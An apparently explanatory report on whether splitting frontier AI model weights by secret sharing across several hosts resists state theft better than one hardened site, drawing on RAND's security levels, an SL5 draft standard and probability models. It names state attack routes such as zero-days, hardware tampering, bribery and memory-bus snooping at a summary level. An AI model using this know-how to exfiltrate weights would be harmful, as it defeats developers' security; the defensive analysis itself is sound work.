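# Splitting frontier model weights across several hosts or keeping them at one hardened site: which resists state theft better?

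## The two designs and the attacker they face

A stored AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. A developer that fears a foreign state will steal its weights can choose between two broad designs. The single-site design keeps the weights whole and runs the model only inside one heavily defended facility. The split design uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that turns the weights into several pieces called shares, and places each share with a different host. No single host has the weights, so a thief must break into several. But the split design needs more machines, network links and staff, and one software flaw or well-placed spy may expose several hosts at once.

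### What a thief gains

RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, singles out weights for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only ordinary computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

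Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies. The developer's safeguards, such as misuse monitoring and account closures, run on its own servers and do not apply to a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leak irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its time.

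The size of frontier models, the most capable of their day, gives the defender some help. They fill terabytes, and copying that much data is easier to notice or slow down than stealing a password. The know-how behind a model, however, sits in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. Neither design does much to prevent that. Nor does either stop distillation, in which an outsider trains an imitation on the model's answers, since users receive the same answers in both cases. A state would certainly consider these routes, but they hardly affect the choice between one site and several.

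### What a state can bring

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity. OC4 covers the standard operations of the leading cyber powers, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year. OC5 covers the handful of top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's highest security level, SL5, could plausibly thwart most OC5 operations.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from a non-profit, cross-industry task force. It assumes that the OC5 attacker can mount an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use state infrastructure and access built up over decades.

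These figures are planning assumptions, not measurements. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on publicly known cases are likely to be too low.

RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights, in nine groups. They include unknown software flaws (zero-days), tampering with equipment before delivery, reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions, bribery, extortion, getting a chosen candidate hired and armed break-in. Eight of the 38 look infeasible for criminals and other lesser attackers but feasible for states. States can also reuse much of their equipment, and RAND notes that repeating an attack can therefore cost far less than developing it. Under the split design,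 breaching the second host may cost a state much less than breaching the first.

Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign power that copies the weights in secret. A developer faces a considerably harder problem if its own government is prepared to use force or legal power at home, but the comparison does not cover that case.

### How secret sharing works

A secret-sharing scheme has a threshold, usually written *t*. The textbook Joy of Cryptography defines it so that any *t* shares can recover the secret and any fewer reveal nothing about it. A scheme with *n* shares is called a *t*-of-*n* scheme, and in an *n*-of-*n* scheme recovery takes every share.

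The simplest version is additive 3-of-3 sharing. Suppose the secret is 42 and only the last two digits of any sum count (arithmetic modulo 100). The dealer, who starts with the secret, draws two numbers at random, say 17 and 88. The third share must then be 37, because 17 + 88 + 37 = 142, which ends in 42. Each host receives one of the three numbers. If a thief steals 17 and 88, the third share could still be any number from 0 to 99 with equal probability, and each would give a different secret. Two shares therefore reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power the thief has. For a model, the dealer repeats this for every weight with a much larger modulus. Each share is then at least as big as the model, so each of the three hosts stores a terabyte-sized file that looks like random noise.

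Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme allows other thresholds. As the textbook *Cryptography* describes it, the dealer picks a random polynomial of degree at most *t* − 1 whose constant term is the secret, and gives each holder one point on the curve. Any *t* points determine the curve and therefore the secret, but *t* − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well.

The choice of threshold balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. Under 3-of-3, the thief needs all three hosts, but if one host loses its share and there is no backup, the weights are gone. Under 2-of-3, the developer can lose one host and recover, but the thief needs only two. Under 3-of-5, the thief needs three hosts and has five to choose from.

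### Four arrangements and where a whole copy remains

A whole copy is a complete set of the weights in usable form, wherever it exists. Ordinary training produces one, since the dealer must have the weights before splitting them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies the weights after post-training, the last stage of a model's development, as the most likely immediate target, and notes that many people have access to them through their work on building the model. Both designs have this exposure, and how much it weakens the case for splitting depends on probabilities that need separate treatment.

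After training, "splitting the model" can mean at least four things. Researchers often study these methods as ways for several parties to share control, so that nobody can run the model without the others' consent, rather than as defenses against theft. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), for instance, lists model splitting, computing on shares, computing on encrypted data and secure hardware as separate routes to shared control. These methods differ greatly in what a thief would find at one host.

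One way to split the weights is to store a share with each of several providers and have a machine collect the shares and rebuild the weights when someone wants to run the model. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) traces one form of this idea to IBM, which in 2010 considered spreading shares over several cloud servers because no single server deserved full trust. No storage host holds a complete copy, but the machines that run the model do. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in the memory of AI chips, describes how common serving software keeps the weights there in large continuous blocks and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. It also describes an attacker who attaches a snooping device to the server's internal connections and reconstructs the model from the traffic. Splitting the weights in storage therefore protects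 an idle backup, but a model that answers users all day has its complete weights in memory the whole time.

**Shares in storage and in use.** Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets the hosts compute on their shares without ever reassembling the secret. Suppose the hosts from the example also hold shares of a second secret, 5, in the form 60, 21 and 24. To add the secrets, each host adds its two numbers, again keeping two digits, which gives 77, 9 and 61. These add up to 147, or 47, which is 42 + 5. No host has seen 42, 5 or 47. Multiplication is harder because the product of two shared numbers contains terms that mix different hosts' shares, which no host can compute alone. The hosts have to exchange masked messages, and a neural network multiplies constantly, so the method is slow and needs a lot of communication. At the end, the hosts pool only their shares of the answer. No host has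 a whole copy of the weights while the model runs, and the only whole copies left are those from training and any backups the developer has kept.

**Sharing only the decryption key.** The weights sit in an encrypted file, and the developer guards or splits the key, which is tiny next to the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which describes such a file format, assumes that the thief has the complete file but lacks the key. It also assumes a trustworthy key service and does not cover how to defend it. That service could hold the key whole or spread it over several hosts by secret sharing. In threshold decryption, which Desmedt and Slinko describe, each holder applies its share of the key to the encrypted message, and a trusted combiner puts the partial results together. For weights, the combiner or the machine behind it ends up with a whole copy, as in the first arrangement. A single site can also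 split its key, so doing this does not by itself amount to the split design. Thiergart and colleagues suggest cryptographic split knowledge as a way to require two people to approve any operation on the weights within one site.

A developer can split a neural network by layer, giving the first layers to one host and the rest to another. Each host can read its own part, so this is not secret sharing. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much protection it gives in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*. They trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, wiped one part of each network at a time, and measured how much retraining restored the original performance. In many settings it took about 40% of the original training cost, and reaching a somewhat lower performance often cost much less. The number of missing weights made little difference. They call their figures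 upper bounds because a thief may find faster methods. The networks were also small by present standards. As an illustration only, 40% of the $200 million that RAND cites for Gemini Ultra is $80 million, well within the budget of an OC5 operation.

In this last arrangement no host has a whole copy, and this can remain true even during training, which is its main attraction. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose it for networks of volunteers, where a participant could keep leaving and rejoining until he has collected every stage of the model. If he controls a fraction *p* of the machines, and the model has *S* stages with *R* copies of each, they estimate his chance of success within *T* time steps at roughly (*pRT*)^*S*, which rises steeply with time. To prevent this, they multiply the outgoing weights of one stage by a random matrix, and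 the incoming weights of the next by its inverse, at regular intervals. The model computes the same function as before, but stages copied at different times no longer work together. On two small language models, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time. The defence works only if the attacker never holds all the stages at once, and a state that had broken into every host might hold them all.

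MPC and division by layers both keep the weights apart while the model is in service, but only MPC keeps them secret-shared, so that no single host can read any part of them. MPC is therefore the split design that competes directly with a hardened site. At a hardened site the weights are whole and, as Thiergart and colleagues accept, unencrypted during computation. Their draft confines the weights to a weight enclave, an isolated subnetwork in one physical facility. It allows several enclaves at different facilities, but if each has a complete copy, a thief needs to breach only one, whereas stealing a full set of split weights means breaching several hosts.

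### Attackers who read and attackers who interfere

MPC's protection also depends on how a captured host behaves. A passive attacker only reads what the host sees and lets it follow the protocol. An active attacker also makes the host break the protocol, for example by sending false messages. Protocols that guard only against the passive case, which cryptographers often call "honest but curious", are simpler.

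*PrivDNN* (2026) divides a network between two parties and protects part of it with encryption instead of shares. Its basic version assumes that both parties follow the protocol. A party that cheats can send the encrypted weights to the other, which decrypts them and sends them back, giving the cheater the complete model. The paper proposes countering this with an extra layer of obfuscation that lowers accuracy by at most 0.1%. An intelligence service that controls a host has no reason to follow the protocol, so a split design meant to resist states needs one that withstands active attackers.

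### The question

The question is which design makes a state less likely to obtain usable weights within a fixed period, if both cost the same and provide the same service to users.

The comparison assumes equal budgets, so three hosts must split what one site would spend on itself and also pay for the links between them. It also assumes equal service, which rules out comparing shares of an idle backup with a model in daily use. "Usable" means the complete weights, or enough of them that the thief can cheaply fill in the rest. Most of a model's layers may well qualify, but one additive share does not. The period matters because a patient thief can take one share this year and another two years later, unless the hosts have replaced all the shares in between. The relevant number is how many hosts a thief must breach, which can be fewer than the total. If a three-host protocol tolerates only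 one captured host, two breaches are enough.

Theft is also only one of the harms. Thiergart and colleagues set three objectives, the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the model, and observe that states have reason to deny such a system to a rival as well as to acquire it. Sabotage, in which an attacker alters the weights or the answers, and loss of service must be assessed separately, because splitting can lower the risk of theft while raising the risk of both. Under 3-of-3, an attacker who controls one host cannot steal the weights but can halt the model. The host's lawful owner can also halt it. Desmedt and Slinko show that parties may have their own good reasons to withhold their shares, from hope of an advantage to disapproval of what the others intend to do.

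## What security standards and experts recommend

The main published advice on protecting weights from states concerns facilities that hold the complete weights. It describes what a serious single-site design would contain, and much of its reasoning applies equally to hosts that each hold a share.

### How RAND built its five levels

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, come from RAND's 2024 study, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. Six held national security posts in government, and six came from the information security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two insider-threat specialists.

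The team first listed 38 attack routes. It included a route only if it had found a real case, if most experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. With the experts' help, it then scored how feasible each route was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It assigned each defence against a route to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. The team adjusted the lists after further rounds of expert comment.

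| Level | Attacker it should stop | Where the weights may be | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centres | No number set |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | On servers only, never on laptops | No number set |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | In a few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber powers | In isolated storage with a hardware limit on output | 4 |
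| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND presents the lists as estimates of the minimum each level needs and warns that they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

### The case for few copies

Ordinary work produces extra copies of a model, such as intermediate versions from a training run, temporary copies a researcher forgot to delete, and backups. RAND lists these less secure copies as a separate attack route, because a thief who finds one bypasses the main defences. Better protection of the main database would not have prevented either of two examples RAND gives from other fields: the theft of a laptop with records on 17.5 million US veterans and serving personnel, and a breach in which attackers reached backups of Uber's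 user data in a less secure test environment.

At SL2, the developer consolidates all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls. RAND calls this critical because many other controls depend on it. A security team cannot log access to a copy, or limit what leaves it, without knowing that the copy exists. At SL3, employees can no longer make copies on their own. Each additional full copy, such as one for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

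RAND also bases its argument for concentration on the attack surface, meaning all the programs, interfaces and devices through which an attacker might get in. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding the bug is a detail. By SL4, the remaining surface should be small enough for people to review, monitor and test with simulated attacks from end to end, often by hand. One small system is easier to examine this way than several large ones.

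All this is a strong argument against keeping whole copies at several sites, since a thief can choose the weakest. It is a weaker argument against splitting the weights into shares, since a host with a single share does not hold an extra copy in RAND's sense. Splitting does increase the attack surface, because each host has its own machines and administrators and the hosts must communicate, but a thief has to compromise several hosts to get the weights. Splitting does not protect a forgotten whole copy, so a developer who runs a model on shares but leaves an old training version on a research server has gained very little. Every backup of a share also gives the thief another place to look for it.

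Keeping the weights in one place also makes it possible to limit how much data leaves. One of RAND's options at SL3 lets authorised researchers run any code on the weights, inside an environment that restricts total output to, for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND suggests that each researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one account would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model, but 50 accounts working together would need only 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because heavily compressed weights still perform decently and, in models that use only some of their parts for each word, a fraction of the weights might be dangerous by itself. On that assumption, the 50 accounts would need at most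 two months, so developers would need to limit total output as well as the output of each account.

### Several layers at one site

SL3 calls for two independent security layers, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. This provides defence in depth, so that one control still holds when another fails. RAND ties the rising number to zero-days, because it regards an attacker with 50 of them, who can defeat software monitoring and a modest number of layers, as a very different problem from an attacker with two. States can acquire many zero-days. Chinese law requires people who find flaws to tell the state before telling the manufacturer, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know of most flaws reported from China before they are repaired.

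Under the layer requirement, a thief must also succeed several times to steal from a single site. The choice is therefore between placing the barriers one behind another around the whole weights and dividing the barriers among hosts that each hold a share. A thief who gets past or around every layer at a single site has the model. In a split design, a thief who does the same at one host has only one share and must start again at another, although he may be able to reuse what he has learned. However, three hosts that divide one site's budget may not each be able to afford eight layers.

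The number of security layers means little without knowing which attacks they stop. RAND warns that spending on defenses against one type of attack does not make up for a gap in defenses against another. Eight barriers against network intruders may do nothing to stop a bribed administrator or a tampered chip. The same caution applies to the number of hosts. How much additional layers or hosts reduce the risk depends on how independent they are, which is a question for probability models.

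### RAND's doubts about the highest level

At SL5, the developer buys software and hardware only from extremely reliable sources or makes them itself. Nobody enters the facility unsupervised, and there is no emergency procedure for recovering a lost key. Security takes priority over service, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The hardest part was securing a model in production, because a model that serves the public needs some connection to the outside. RAND did not think standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing an AI counterpart to the hardware security module, a sealed device that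 uses a cryptographic key on request but never releases it.

Even networks meant to be completely isolated can leak. One expert told RAND that on classified networks with no intended connection to the internet, automated tests detect unintended communication about 300 times a year. RAND also cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware families over 15 years, all with suspected links to states, that crossed air gaps through USB devices. An isolated site is much harder to breach than a connected one, but a state can do it, and one breach may be enough to steal the weights if the site holds them whole.

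### What the SL5 Task Force would build

Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their task force brings together about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. Their March 2026 draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

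The outer boundary is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. It may span several sites, including remote offices, joined by encrypted links. Anything that reads the weights directly (training, answering queries, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings) must run in weight enclaves inside this network. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may develop programs there interactively. Experiments with unreviewed code run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

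A developer with enclaves at several facilities must not connect them directly by network. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make training one model across distant sites infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative that synchronises training across the sites once a day, using storage media carried between them.

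**The cap on outbound data.** Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, even if an intruder has taken over the software inside undetected. For example, a terabyte would take just under 12 days to leave at one megabyte per second and about three years at ten kilobytes per second. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a cap. They say the method assumes that the model is far larger than the answers that must leave. To keep the answers small, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and summarising results before they cross the boundary.

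A cap on outbound traffic would also help protect a split design, because a share is at least as large as the model and takes at least as long to steal. But hosts that compute on shares must exchange data, and it would take measurements of how much traffic multiparty computation generates to tell whether it fits under a useful cap. If it doesn't, the split design loses a defence that a single site can have.

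For every link between facilities, the draft prescribes at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not by itself expose the link. The US National Security Agency calls this the Rule of Two. The reasoning for splitting weights among different hosts is similar. The general NIST catalogue notes that diversity adds complexity and management work, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. This warning applies to both encryption devices and hosts.

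Thiergart and colleagues also require traffic that leaves an enclave's secure area to run through a protected distribution system (hardened conduit and lines with alarms), even if the traffic is encrypted. This rule suits neighbouring buildings much better than hosts in different cities.

They leave open whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several approved encryption devices in a row. This uncertainty matters more to the split design, which cannot run a model without links between its hosts. It matters even before the model runs, because the dealer has to deliver the shares, and a state that recorded and decrypted every delivery would have a complete set without breaching any host. The developer could avoid this by sending the shares on physical media, as the draft requires for large transfers from enclaves. Splitting also limits the loss if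 only one link fails during delivery, since the thief gets one share instead of the whole model that a single link might otherwise have carried. This advantage shrinks if the same pair of devices protects every link.

It is unclear whether hosts that hold shares would count as weight enclaves under the draft. If they did, the ban on direct connections would rule out multiparty computation between facilities. A developer might argue that the ban has no purpose here because a share reveals nothing about the weights, but the draft does not address this case.

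The site's network has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where the model's main value lies in internal work. If both designs must provide the same service, theirs can fairly be compared with a split design that also serves internal users, but not with one that serves the public, because a single site would have to give up part of its isolation to do that.

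### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights during calculation, when they must be unencrypted. It keeps the decrypted data in a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the computer cannot read. Even someone with full control of the operating system should see only encrypted data.

The manufacturer builds an identity key into the chip. When the chip starts, it records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. The owner of the weights checks this signed record remotely, a step called attestation, and sends the encrypted weights only if the chip is genuine and runs approved software. In the version Thiergart and colleagues want, the AI accelerator (the specialised chip that runs the model) blocks the host computer's access to the relevant memory before decrypting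 anything, and restores access only after encrypting the results. The chips also encrypt traffic between them.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on this and one other point, the importance of modern, well-run basic security systems. They expected confidential computing to be a major improvement and feasible in the near term, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND includes it at SL4 "when available".

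By March 2026 commercial accelerators offered some of these functions, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps:

- On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and the checking of code depend on a trusted environment in the computer's main processor. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection may therefore get around the accelerator's as well.
- Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what their products promise to resist. A state that can tamper with equipment or enter a building will not respect that exclusion.
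- Existing products cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations into a way of getting data out. A research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, checks that tasks run in an approved sequence and does not need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, a developer could permit only large blocks of operations that somebody has verified in advance, at the price of more complicated software.

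Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers must request them while a chip is still being designed. The task force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Confidential computing and multiparty computation both aim to let a machine work on weights that its operator cannot read. Confidential computing keeps the weights whole inside protected hardware, so their safety depends on the manufacturer and on the chip's resistance to attack. With multiparty computation, their safety depends on the thief failing to capture enough hosts to reconstruct them. A developer could combine the two by running each host's part of the protocol on protected hardware. That would make each host harder to breach, but if they all used the same chip, one flaw could weaken them all.

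### Two publications from the summer of 2026

The strongest recent support for the single-site design is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. Components have as few functions as possible, and engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical ones meet their specifications. RAND concludes that developers can build such facilities today with proven technologies.

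The new claim is narrower than the 2024 judgement it appears to reverse. It concerns trained models in facilities with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Because of these constraints, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND also urges interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is about feasibility and does not rest on any such site's record of withstanding attacks. Even so, it raises the standard for a split design, which must now be compared with this kind of facility rather than an ordinary data centre with more guards. Neither splitting nor a facility for running models protects the cluster that trained them.

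*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first public draft of SP 800-239, from NIST, the US standards institute, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Comments closed on 25 September 2026. The draft starts from the ordinary data centre. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and divides both into zones for computing, storage, access and management.

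Their description shows that common practice is far from a weight enclave. The storage zone often takes in data from outside systems and may share models with external parties. The access zone does much more than it would at a supercomputing centre. Fast networks join accelerators across many racks into what is effectively one machine, whose memory holds the model's parameters. A thief inside such a facility would have many more ways to get the weights out than the SL5 draft permits.

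Guo and Tomlinson cover only this computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the control of power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a companion project, and regard their draft as groundwork for later guidelines. A developer could therefore follow any guidelines based on it and still be open to several of the routes a state would use.

### No recommendation on secret sharing

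Thiergart and colleagues do not mention secret sharing or multiparty computation as protection for weights. The closest measure they mention is split knowledge for two-person approval, which does not split the weights themselves. RAND's summary tables of measures for its five security levels also include neither method, though they do include encryption, isolation and confidential computing.

Neither RAND nor the task force endorses splitting the weights, but neither reports having compared a split design with a hardened site and found it worse, so their silence should not be read as rejection. RAND kept out of its SL5 list anything that would require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. This rule may have excluded running a frontier model on shares, though that is a guess. The task force's draft covers only what developers must begin years ahead.

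### How much weight expert judgement can bear

RAND's experts disagreed about the defences as well as about the strongest attackers. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details on SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others maintained that no system could ever significantly obstruct a top-priority state operation.

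Splitting helps most if a good site stops many state theft attempts but not all. If a well-run SL3 site can stop every state, splitting adds cost and complexity for almost no benefit. If no site can seriously hinder a state, splitting will not help much either, since an attacker who can nearly always breach one host can probably breach three.

RAND's experts also agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which were most effective. For example, some called the cap on outgoing data an incredibly useful tool that hardly affects legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues' draft nevertheless relies on this cap to hold when everything else has failed. If the sceptics are right, a single site built to that draft is weaker than it appears.

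These documents share sources and contributors, so they don't independently confirm one another. The task force took its highest level from RAND, which also produced the design for inference data centres. At least three people RAND thanked for their contributions in 2024, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, also appear in the acknowledgments of the 2026 draft. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have experience with state attackers and much of that experience is secret, but anything this small group overlooks could be missing from every document.

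The feasibility scores also do not give the per-site breach probability, which is the chance that a state obtains what one well-defended site holds within a stated period. They refer to a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack can count as successful if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and the team describes the scores as a conceptual centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The scores do help a developer decide which defences to consider.

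## Probability models of one breach against several

RAND's feasibility scores are not breach probabilities, so a numerical comparison of the two designs has to assume them. Suppose that over a given period a state has a 0.10 chance of stealing the weights from a hardened single site. The split design places one share with each of three cheaper hosts, and the state has a 0.30 chance of obtaining each host's share. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real site, so they and all the results derived from them are illustrative.

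Some security specialists reject probability models because attackers act deliberately, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answer that although the attacker's intention explains how a breach happens, the defender still does not know whether or when the next attack will succeed. The defender's probability is a strength of belief about a one-off event. They concede that extrapolating from statistics is nearly impossible for attacks by hostile governments. This section therefore uses models for what they can still do, which is to show that one design beats another over a wide range of inputs or to identify the input that determines which design is better.

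### The two designs as fault trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top. The analyst works down from it, identifying at each step the immediate causes that are necessary and sufficient to produce the event above. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them are needed. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) sets out the method for NASA, whose engineers use it to find combinations of minor failures that together cause a disaster.

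In the fault tree for either design, the top event is "the state obtains usable weights". With a single site, this happens if the state breaches the hardened site or finds a whole copy somewhere else, such as the training cluster or a backup, so these two events feed an OR gate. The breach event has an AND gate below it, because the state has to get past every security layer.

The tree for a 3-of-3 split has the same branch for whole copies as the single-site tree, but replaces the hardened site with an AND gate that has one input for each host. It also needs a branch for the common-cause event, in which a single flaw, person or operation opens all the hosts together. This branch connects directly to the OR gate at the top, bypassing the AND gate. Under 2-of-3, the thief can choose from three pairs of hosts, so an OR gate over the three pairs replaces the single AND gate.

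The model could go into far more detail, down to individual servers and staff, but Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against going deeper than the data support, since extra branches add uncertainty and make the result harder to read. They also note that if the analyst gives a particular shared cause its own branch, the general figure for common causes must leave it out. This matters for the split design, where one administrator might have accounts at all three hosts.

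### A ceiling that does not depend on independence

To steal weights under an n-of-n split, a thief has to breach every host, and that includes the best-defended one. Any course of events in which all the hosts fall is also one in which the best host falls. The chance of the whole theft therefore cannot exceed the chance of breaching the best host:

P(all *n* hosts) ≤ the smallest of P(host 1), …, P(host *n*)

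This holds however closely the breaches depend on each other. It would hold even if the attacker had one exploit that worked everywhere.

In the example, the probability that the attacker breaches all three hosts in the same period is at most 0.30, since each host has a 0.30 chance of being breached. It could be as low as zero, in the odd case where the attacker never succeeds at all three together. The single site's 0.10 lies between these bounds, so we cannot tell from the per-host figures alone which design is safer. If breaches were independent, the probability would be 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.027, about a quarter of the single site's risk. Under independence, the split would remain safer as long as each host's breach probability stayed below about 0.46.

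If the hardened site holds one of the three shares, the maximum probability of theft drops to 0.10, however weak the other two hosts are. An n-of-n split can therefore do worse than a single site only if its best host is weaker than that site, if whole copies remain elsewhere, or if splitting makes a host easier to breach. If both designs have the same budget, the split's best host is likely to be weaker than the single site.

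Splitting could make each host easier to breach, since a captured host can send malicious messages to the others. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in a set of redundant servers, where an attacker who penetrates one can use it to subvert the rest, so a breach of any server can compromise the whole set. In the extreme case, whoever captures one of the three hosts can always capture the other two. The thief then needs only one success in three independent tries, which has a probability of 1 − 0.70³ = 0.657. The ceiling still holds, but each host's own risk rises from 0.30 to 0.657. An estimate of each host's risk must therefore include attacks that arrive through the other hosts.

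### What a lower threshold costs

With a threshold below *n*, the thief can leave the best host alone, and the ceiling no longer applies.

For three independent hosts at 0.30 each, the chance of breaching exactly two is 3 × 0.30² × 0.70 = 0.189. Adding the 0.027 chance of breaching all three gives 0.216. A 2-of-3 split is therefore more than twice as risky as the single site at 0.10, even assuming independence, which favors the split. To match the single site, the developer would have to reduce each host's risk to below about 0.20. Spare hosts also raise the risk at higher thresholds. A thief who needs three hosts has a 0.163 chance of success under 3-of-5, compared with 0.027 under 3-of-3.

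Dependence between breaches can make a 2-of-3 split worse than one weak host. Suppose the attacker always breaches either no host or exactly two, and each of the three pairs is breached with probability 0.15. Each host belongs to two pairs, so its own risk is still 0.30, but the attacker gets the weights with probability 0.45. This pattern is contrived, though something like it could arise if each pair of hosts shared a different supplier.

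Repairing lost shares can unintentionally lower the threshold. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2017) explain in *Introduction of Improved Repairing Locality into Secret Sharing Schemes with Perfect Security* that if fewer hosts than the threshold can rebuild any missing share, they can also rebuild enough shares to recover the secret, so their number becomes the real threshold.

In Fu and colleagues' example, 12 shares are divided into three groups of four, and eight shares are enough to recover the secret. Each group stores a curve that passes through its four shares, so that it can repair one locally. A server that stores the complete formula for that curve in effect holds all four shares. A thief who breached two such servers in different groups would have eight shares and could recover the secret. Fu and colleagues suggest dividing the repair information into five pieces, four of which are needed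 for a repair, and hiding the fifth on a randomly chosen server outside the group.

A developer who only wants protection against loss can more safely keep 3-of-3 and back up each share separately. If each backup carried an independent theft risk of 0.15, the thief's chance of getting a given share would rise from 0.30 to about 0.41, and the chance of getting all three would rise to 0.066, still far below the 0.216 for 2-of-3. However, backups do not keep the model running while a host is down, so a developer who cannot tolerate interruptions may still prefer the lower threshold and accept the higher theft risk.

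### One event that opens all the hosts

Three hosts may run the same operating system, use the same chips or employ the same contractor. Littlewood and Strigini show why this matters using the example of a group of servers. If the attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server, the effort grows in proportion to the number of servers. But if the attacker finds a defect that leaves a back door in all of them, breaking into the additional servers takes almost no extra effort. Placing the servers far apart helps against fire or armed attack, but not against a defect in the software they share.

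Let *c* be the probability that a common-cause event opens all three hosts within the period. To see the effect of dependence alone, each host's overall risk should stay at 0.30. A host can fall through the common event or, if that does not happen, through a separate breach with probability *q*. So 0.30 = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, which gives

*q* = (0.30 − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The thief succeeds against a 3-of-3 split if the common event occurs, or if it does not and three separate breaches do:

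total = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³

| Chance of a common event, *c* | Separate risk at each host, *q* | Total for 3-of-3 | Total for 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.027 | 0.216 |
| 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.067 | 0.213 |
| 0.089 | 0.232 | 0.100 | 0.213 |
| 0.10 | 0.222 | 0.110 | 0.214 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The 3-of-3 split has a lower probability of theft than the single site at *c* = 0.05 and a higher one at *c* = 0.10, with the break-even near 0.089. At the break-even, three separate breaches contribute only about 0.011 to the total, and the common event contributes the rest. As a rough rule, the split is safer if the chance of one event opening every host is somewhat smaller than the chance of breaching the hardened site. The 2-of-3 split has a higher probability of theft than the single site in every row.

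Adding hosts does not solve this problem. At *c* = 0.05, going from three hosts to five under n-of-n lowers the total from 0.067 to 0.051, and no number of hosts can bring it below 0.05. After the first few hosts, a developer gains more by removing something the hosts have in common than by adding another host.

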